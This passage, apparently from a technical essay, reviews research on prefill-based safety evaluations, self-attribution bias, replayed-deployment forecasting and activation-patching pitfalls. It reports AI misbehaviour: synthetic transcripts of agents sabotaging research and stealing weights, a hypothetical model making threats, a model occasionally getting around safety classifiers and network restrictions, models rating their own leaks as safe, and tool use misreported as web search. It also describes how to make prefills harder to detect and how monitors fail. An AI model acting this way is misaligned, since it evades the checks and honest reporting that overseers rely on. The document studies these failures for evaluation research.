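P(carries out the plan) = P(starts) × P(continues | starts)

Suppose Alex begins a threat in one rollout out of 10,000, and completes a prefilled threat 80% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.8 completed threats per 10,000 rollouts, but only if the 80% also applies to threats that Alex begins without a prefill, which it may not. Before beginning a threat, Alex has probably reasoned towards making one, while a prefilled threat may follow reasoning that was leading to a farewell. If the researcher has even a few threats that Alex began without a prefill, they can resample from the first lines of those threats and compare the completion rate with the 80%.

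A completed prefill therefore shows what the model does once such text is in its context. This matters even if the model never starts a threat itself, because the text could come from an attacker or from another agent whose work the model takes over. A refusal shows only that the model rejected a plan someone else wrote. It might still continue a plan of its own, which would fit the situation better and follow from its own reasoning.

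### The misalignment-continuation test

Wang and colleagues built a test of this kind from 500 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents sabotage research, steal weights or access data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them repeatedly for realism. The researchers cut each transcript at a late point where the agent was misbehaving, presented the earlier turns to the tested model as its own, and let the model write one more message.

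Newer models mostly declined to continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models were far less likely to admit that anything had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 admitted it most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

The test is meant to measure whether a model tends to correct misconduct, including its own. But a model could also score well because it recognised that it hadn't written the earlier turns, or that it was being tested. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether the earlier messages were its own, it answered "not me" in 88% of cases.

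This experiment had no control transcripts written by the model itself, so nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misconduct too. A model that denied writing anything shameful would score just as well. The question also mentioned prefill attacks, which may have suggested the answer. The 88% therefore shows that Opus 4.5 usually denies writing such transcripts when asked, but not whether it can tell them from its own.

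Evaluators still use prefilling, and Wang and colleagues cite the 2026 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples. Developers also have more direct evidence about what models do unprompted. The summary of alignment findings in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) draws on an automated behavioural audit and on monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Monitoring detected occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. All of them were aimed at finishing the user's task. The model took these actions by itself in real work, but at that rate finding one takes more than 10,000 completions on average.

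### Why the benchmark asks about tea and coffee

To measure recognition separately from dislike of bad behaviour, Wang and colleagues used questions with nothing at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. A model may reject a prefilled confession of fraud because of its safety training, or a political opinion because it conflicts with the character its developers gave it, but neither explanation applies to a preference about video games.

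GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, which came down to 1,527 after the removal of duplicates, and seven paraphrases of each. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if it chose the same option all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652. They then inserted text that argued either for the model's usual choice or against it, and measured two things:

- *Resistance* means that the model's final answer departs from the position in the inserted text.
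- *Detection* means that the model answers "not me" to a follow-up question about whether someone tampered with its earlier text. It has to answer at once, without reasoning.

Detection accuracy needs a correction for models that deny everything, so Wang and colleagues report

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of tampered cases flagged + share of untampered cases accepted)

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% at detecting tampered reasoning that argued against its preference, where chance is 50%. This score is the average of the share of tampered text it flagged and the share of untampered text it correctly left unflagged. It never flagged untampered text, so the second share is 100% and the first must be about 35%. It therefore missed most of the tampering, but was reliable when it said a text wasn't its own. It resisted the tampered reasoning in 48.6% of cases.

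The detection rate depends heavily on how the researchers ask. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the tampered reasoning. When they left out any mention of prefill attacks, its accuracy fell for all three kinds of prefill. A low score with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model can't detect tampering.

The visible thinking block alone apparently doesn't explain the 95%, although the model's explanations give one reason for caution. When Opus 4.5 reasoned before flagging tampered reasoning, it cited the structure of the reply 97% of the time, mainly the thinking block, which it rarely produces for casual questions. But the untampered examples that Wang and colleagues print for this condition contain the same block, and Opus 4.5 could have flagged at most 8% of the untampered cases, because its balanced accuracy with reasoning allowed was 96%.

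### Noticing and resisting

It would be natural to assume that a model resists a prefill because it has noticed one. Across all the models, kinds of prefill and directions, though, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. For Opus 4.5, the two outcomes came apart in 32% to 40% of trials:

| Where the text went | Flagged it, but followed it | Resisted it, without flagging it |
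|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Part of the gap may come from timing. The detection question comes after the model has answered and reveals that tampering is possible, so a model can begin to suspect its text too late to change its answer. Warning Opus 4.5 in advance raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28.

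Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted passages without changing their arguments. This raised the odds of detection by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and almost 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had essentially no effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of between 6.5 and 32, depending on the model, but had a much smaller effect on detection in the Claude models. Detection in Gemini 3 Flash instead depended on whether the text opposed the model's preference, and not on its style.

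Evaluators can use the first result to make prefills harder to detect. When the writer of the inserted text could imitate five of Opus 4.5's own answers, the model's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance also fell, but by less. Models that seemed unable to detect prefills can also detect them if the style is strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of passages in capital letters but 96% of those in cutesy internet baby talk.

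Resistance can be explained without assuming that the model recognizes the tampering. The benchmark includes only preferences that the model expressed seven times out of seven, and resistance rose steeply with that consistency while detection stayed flat. A model with a firm preference for indie games would probably return to it even if its own reasoning had drifted towards blockbusters. To estimate how much of the 48.6% resistance is ordinary self-correction, a researcher could collect natural rollouts that lean away from the model's preference halfway through and count how many return to it.

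Results on weightier questions support this reading. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 items about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. With tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. It objected more abruptly, but treated the inserted text as a leading question or as its own mistake. For example, after a prefilled turn condemned waking a niece for school, it reversed the verdict and said it had been overthinking. This is somewhat reassuring for safety evaluations, because evaluators hope a model will drop a bad idea even when it takes the idea for its own.

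### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

Longer transcripts contain many other clues. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 harmless transcripts, including programming tasks and ordinary chats, and asked models whether they had written them. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached 80% balanced accuracy on the programming tasks and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 reached 41% and 74%. If the models were relying on a general sense of authorship, they would not differ in which kind of transcript they judged more accurately.

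Success was one clue to authorship, as GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the solution worked. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the fix and said that it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

The testing software introduced another clue by sometimes attaching hidden tags with encoded message identifiers to GPT-5.2's turns when it reloaded saved transcripts. The transcript viewer didn't show these tags, but the text sent to the model included them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as its reason for answering "not me". Removing them changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On other transcripts the effect was smaller and sometimes in the opposite direction. Researchers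 who use prefills need to inspect the raw request, because a transcript viewer may not show everything the model receives.

To compare models on equal terms, Wang and colleagues also replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations with text from another source. They then asked each model how likely it was that the turn had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80 (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three older GPT models did worse than chance.

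When asked only to continue, each of the 14 models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a reply with a passage about a programming tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when asked only to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the interruption. In *Prefill awareness*, a forum post that preceded the paper, Africa, Souly and colleagues also found that models' ability to detect tampering was inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

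A model's failure to mention a prefill is therefore weak evidence that it didn't notice the prefill, and weaker evidence that the prefill had no effect. But a model that flags the text only when asked may not have been treating it as foreign before the question.

### Altered reasoning

In an informal 2025 study, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues edited the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, though they were more likely to notice those that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

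Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, extended this to four open-weight models and several kinds of edit. The models detected edits no better than chance without a warning and only modestly better with one, often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain or replaced all of it with another model's. They were about as good at spotting changes in other models' reasoning as in their own, so they were probably noticing oddities in general.

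When told that a single step had changed, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits in percentage terms. We'd expect this if the models find changes by noticing implausible content, since a paraphrase may be close to something the model would have written itself.

These scores look much worse than those of Claude Opus 4.5 under strong prompting, but the experiments differ in too many ways to rank the models. Napa and colleagues edited real reasoning on difficult exam questions, while Wang and colleagues inserted opinions into a visible thinking block. Napa and colleagues also suspect that closed models, which they couldn't prefill, would do better.

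A model may notice a conflict and still not act on it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) planted false claims about what the user had asked for. Without a warning, models reasoned about the planted topic with no sign of conflict. A warning changed the reasoning but not the outcome. In one case, the user had asked about blockchain, and the planted belief was that the topic was mitochondria. The model concluded that the user had typed "mitochondria" by mistake and probably wanted blockchain, but it wrote about mitochondria anyway. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would see the model apparently dealing with the conflict and would miss that its answer still followed the planted belief.

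### Judging its own work

None of the experiments so far shows whether a model behaves differently towards text it really wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. Ten models rated the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the action appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in its next one, when asked.

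Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files when the change appeared in its own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them. Simply telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect.

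The bias was strongest for actions the model had generated itself, and often weak or absent for prefilled ones. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from broken patches with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.89 in the same reply and 0.92 in the next turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats.

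That comparison changes the rater as well as the authorship, so on its own it could reflect a difference between GPT-5 and Claude. Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of authors and raters and found the bias concentrated where the two were the same model, which is better evidence that authorship matters. There were exceptions, including a set of 200 prefilled computer tasks, such as handling scam emails, in which ratings shifted although no model had chosen the actions.

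A self-monitoring system could therefore do very well when tested on prefilled examples and still miss the model's own mistakes. The same gap may affect tests of misaligned plans. If Alex judges a threat more leniently after writing it, a refusal to continue somebody else's threat will make Alex look safer than it is. Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, however, not whether models carry out their plans. They recommend moving the action to a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. This removes most of the problem for monitoring, but it can't be done when testing what the model does next.

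### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can also avoid writing anything by reusing conversations that real users had with an earlier model. Marcus Williams and two colleagues at OpenAI described this approach, called *production evaluations*, in 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed it into a forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. The share of replies in which the new model misbehaves is the forecast of how often it will misbehave after release.

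OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also use production traffic. Some of these consist of prompts that provoked bad behaviour before, so they are a poor guide to how often it occurs. Williams and colleagues instead sample uniformly from about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types for which older difficult prompts also gave a prediction, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, the method did not forecast rates better overall than assuming no change, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

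Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

Only the last reply comes from the new model, however. Its predecessor wrote the earlier assistant turns, which makes them a kind of prefill, and the users were responding to the predecessor too. Williams and colleagues estimated how much this matters by having GPT-5.4 continue two sets of conversations, one begun by GPT-5.2 and one begun by GPT-5.4 itself. With an otherwise perfect simulation, their largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

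The larger errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. One example was calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Tools are especially hard to simulate because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. In a study of internal coding work, another model imitated the tools. Given access to the old code, records of past tool responses and other aids, it imitated them well enough that a model trying to pick the real transcript was right only about half the time.

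The factor of 2.5 is reassuring for ordinary chat between closely related models. It also includes the effect of changes in what users asked, because the two sets of conversations came from different periods. But a chat begun by GPT-5.2 probably has fairly low surprisal under GPT-5.4. An older or unrelated model's turns could be much further off-policy, and their excess surprisal under the new model would give a rough measure of how far. Replaying also gives little evidence about behaviour that builds up over many of the model's own turns, such as a plan it forms early and defends later. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but their categories mostly concerned single replies.

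Replaying conversations can also miss rare behaviour. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then weighting the results to correct the estimate. This would make rare failures easier to find with the same number of replays, but only in situations that users of an earlier model had already reached. If the new model has tools that no earlier model had, the evaluator still has to write the first steps by hand.

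## Patching activations and the risk of waking unused parts of the network

Prefilling leaves the network's own computation alone, whereas activation patching changes it partway through.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with a model that knows where landmarks are. To find which part of the model supplies the city, a researcher takes three steps:

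1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as the output of one layer at the last token.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component matters for recalling the city. Researchers often measure how much the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", which also detects changes too small to flip the answer.

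Researchers face a trade-off in how much to replace. Suppose the two sentences have the same number of tokens and the researcher replaces an entire layer's activations at every position. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the output is then exactly the one for the Eiffel Tower, because the later layers receive nothing from the Colosseum run. Every activation from that layer on is natural, but the experiment hasn't located anything. Replacing a single component narrows down the location but mixes activations from the two runs.

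### Patching a learned direction

Information in a network often lies along directions that span many neurons, so swapping individual neurons can miss it. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns which directions to swap. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. For a sentence such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a bottle to", the algorithm might compute whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. DAS searches for a part of the activation that plays the role of the variable "position of the repeated name".

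Let h be the activation in the run under study and h′ the activation in the run that supplies the new value. DAS rotates both with a learned matrix R, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates the result back:

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRh′]

I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each coordinate that comes from h′ and a zero for each that stays. For a single direction v of length one, this simplifies to

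ĥ = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The activation takes on the other run's value along v and keeps its own value in every perpendicular direction. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only R until the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers then test the trained R on new pairs of inputs. The share of pairs for which the patched network gives the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

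*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) claim more narrowly that an IIA of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Extending that explanation to the unpatched network requires the assumption of invariance.

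An average can also hide inputs where the explanation fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore patches every pair of inputs in both directions and groups the inputs that can exchange states successfully. This separates the inputs that the algorithm explains well from those it doesn't.

### How mixing natural states produces unnatural ones

Grant and colleagues prove that patching can leave the natural region even when both source states are inside it. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One state lies at the right edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top edge, c + (0, r). Patching the second coordinate of the top state into the right state gives c + (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r.

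The result extends to more dimensions. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex regions where patching coordinates between two states in the region never produces a state outside it. If two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, the region of natural states usually isn't a box. The proof then guarantees that some pairs of states will produce an unnatural mixture, but not that a typical pair will.

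Grant and colleagues tested three methods on Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, much as steering does. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rebuilds each activation, with some error, from a small number of learned features. The third method was a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

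Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with the natural ones that each method was meant to reproduce. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the corresponding distance between natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

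Some divergence has no effect. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 disappears, because W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, Grant and colleagues call divergence *harmless* when it doesn't affect the later computation, and *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in contexts that the researcher didn't test. Divergence in the middle layers, for example, may be harmless to a claim about the final answer but pernicious to a claim about those layers.

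### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a network small enough to check by hand. Four numbers, h₁ to h₄, feed into three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and the network answers "A" if the score is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching from B to A therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

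| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A₁ and A₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

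For B₁ after the patch, unit 1 sums to 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, which becomes zero. Unit 2 sums to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and unit 3 sums to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. For B₂, unit 1 sums to 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, unit 2 again sums to zero, and unit 3 sums to −0.5, which becomes zero.

Both patches change the answer to "A", but they do so through different units. B₁ flips entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations, while B₂ flips through unit 1, which A₁ also uses. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both patches as successes.

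Grant and colleagues then project the patched activations onto the natural region for class A, which they define as all weighted averages of natural class-A activations. The flip disappears, so they conclude that divergence caused it. This test is imperfect because, as the table shows, both patched activations project onto the average of A₁ and A₂, which scores zero. Every other point on the line between A₁ and A₂ scores above zero, so the average is the only point on it where the network fails to answer "A".

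The projection therefore also cancels the flip of B₂, although that flip used a unit that is active for a natural class-A input. If an effect vanishes after projection, the projection may be the cause. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units an intervention switches on, which does distinguish the two flips here.

### Changes that show only in another context

A patch can also change the network in ways that don't show in the contexts a researcher tries. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, "C", and a number q that comes from the context. For B₁ after the patch, "A" scores 0.25, "B" always scores 0.25, and "C" scores q − 0.5. Ties go to "A", so the network answers "A" when q is at most 0.75 and "C" when q is higher.

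Without the patch, unit 3 is inactive, so "C" scores q − 1 and beats "B", which scores 0.25, only if q is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues mention only the looser bound of 1.) When q is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network therefore gives an answer that no natural activation would produce in the same context.

They call this a *dormant behavioural change*. An experimenter who kept q near zero would miss it. A patch that seems only to remove Alex's knowledge of the affair could likewise change how Alex handles an inbox that nobody tested. Since no one can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and trying the patch in several contexts.

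### Training patches to stay near natural states

They also adapt a training loss that penalises divergence directly. For each patched activation ĥ, they take natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values the patch is meant to produce. Their average, h*, becomes the target:

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Adding a small amount of this loss to the usual DAS objective in the 7-billion-parameter model reduced divergence without lowering the IIA.

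The clearest numbers come from a synthetic task in which a small network sorted points into ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, with 16 extra dimensions of noise. When Grant and colleagues trained DAS on behaviour alone, the earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions was 0.032. When they used a version of the new loss instead, it fell to 0.007. IIA was above 99% in both cases. The new loss also gave better results when they fitted the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 trained alignments, those with greater divergence tended to have lower accuracy on classes outside the training set.

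This is a good reason to prefer the less divergent patch when two work equally well. Lower divergence doesn't guarantee that the patch uses the natural mechanism, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge, because the loss reduces all divergence alike and a small change can still activate a hidden pathway. The researcher also has to know which natural activations share the intended values. The target, h*, is an average of those activations, so a patch can reach it perfectly and still fail. In the four-number example, h* for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which would not produce the answer "A".

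### Searching for an effect can find the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues show that hidden pathways are possible, but not how often interventions on real language models use them. Liu and Chen approached that question by planting such pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit turns on only when its input exceeds the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so the model's answers to those prompts don't change. When an intervention succeeds, turning the planted units off shows whether its success depended on them.

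One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways visible in the activity of individual neurons, those pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. When they kept DAS from using the directions that really carried gender, it still had successes, mostly through planted pathways. Training rewards DAS for producing the right answer, regardless of how the network reaches it.

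Those percentages don't estimate how common the problem is, because Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found that at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, where about 30% of the restricted search's successes depended on unusual activity in later layers and so may work through the wrong mechanism.

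Their test for such cases reruns the patched model while holding each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the decision no longer holds, it depended on activity outside that range. The test separated planted successes from genuine ones well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when individual neurons behaved unusually. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was new, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The test could therefore have missed pathways of that kind in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, where the measured rate was low. First projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones helped in some settings, but not reliably.

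Simpler checks can mislead in the other direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations that lie far from the natural distribution. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. But a researcher would also expect a large effect from a patch that works through the natural mechanism. The default distance threshold of 2 also looks too low. The library uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the natural spread in each direction. If it applies the formula as written to normally distributed activations of 4,096 numbers, a typical natural activation has a distance of about √4,096, or 64, and would be flagged.

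### The dispute over subspace illusions

The debate over whether DAS finds real mechanisms began before this work on divergence. Makelov and colleagues start with a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Only the third activation contributes to the output. The first is *disconnected* because its weight is zero. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

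Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), because the runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction. This changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had changed to 5. But the third activation, which normally carries the input, is still 1, and no input produces (3, 2, 1). The output changes because the disconnected first activation differs between the runs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to change the dormant second activation, which affects the output.

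Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names in two places after the eighth layer's attention step. One was inside a feed-forward block that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total of every layer's output. In the table, 100% means the patch erased the model's average preference for the correct name, and a higher figure means the patch reversed that preference.

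| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

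The direction in the residual stream works almost as well without its disconnected part, which suggests that it captures something the network uses. The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which makes it hard to argue that such a direction reveals what the block learned.

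Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good representation can have a disconnected part, since natural activations can include directions that the next layer ignores. Their example is the third activation in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input. They report that removing the disconnected part leaves only 20% of the activation's effect.

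That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. The vector gives the full effect when it is scaled back to length one, as the patching formula requires. But the corresponding part of the illusory direction does too, because the network has only one output. The copying network therefore can't be used to check whether removing the disconnected part works as a test. Still, having a disconnected part isn't enough to make a direction illusory.

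Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The feed-forward direction changed only about 4% of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached around 85%. They add that the fall in preference can exaggerate a patch's importance. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by half, although the model's behaviour barely changes.

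In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, however, the model initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. The patch cut the logarithm of those odds by 46.7%, which brings the odds down to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. Several components with effects of that size could together reverse the answer, so the patch had a real effect. A researcher who relied on IIA would probably have rejected this direction anyway, but one who relied on the change in preference might have accepted it.

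Makelov and colleagues also found apparently illusory directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts. A search with so little data can find a direction that inserts the desired answer, so its success is weak evidence of how DAS performs when researchers train it on many examples and test it on others.

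Another possible explanation for the feed-forward result is that the block contains two directions that both carry the names' position but have opposite effects. Patching the whole block would then change little, while patching one direction would change a lot. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is also −1, even though the original outputs differ only because of h₃ and h₄. Makelov and colleagues think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models, and Grant and colleagues agree.

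### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the table, the learned residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If this approximation holds for a change this large, the rest would have contributed about −17 percentage points here.

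In published results, DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, its typical score is two to three times as high. Researchers have often read such results as evidence that DAS isolates a concept more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective. They trained DAS to match the effect of actually changing the input, rather than to make the effect as large as possible. Most of the excess disappeared, so it came largely from the original objective.

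Their finding means that the residual-stream direction's extra 17 points are not additional evidence for it. The finding doesn't make the direction illusory, though, since the direction passes the other tests. Patching the whole state involves no training, so it is a simple baseline for any learned patch at the same place.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates activations, which is a linear operation. Networks may also encode some information nonlinearly, so a researcher might want a more flexible map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. This flexibility creates a severe problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm for the task.

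One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a new activation that makes the network give the required answer. In that case, the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on predicting the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network implements an algorithm if the map is flexible enough.

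The result doesn't apply directly to ordinary DAS, since a linear map can't perform arbitrary computations. But it shows that conclusions from DAS rest on an assumption about how networks encode information, and IIA doesn't test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score. The complexity a map needs may therefore be more informative about a network than the map's final score. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a useful baseline.

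### Board positions that legal play can't reach

An early experiment with Othello-GPT suggests that, despite these problems, an intervention can provide useful evidence even when it puts a network into an impossible situation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer network on 20 million sequences of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

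Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They did this at the latest move and repeated it in five successive layers, because the next layer tended to restore the original board.

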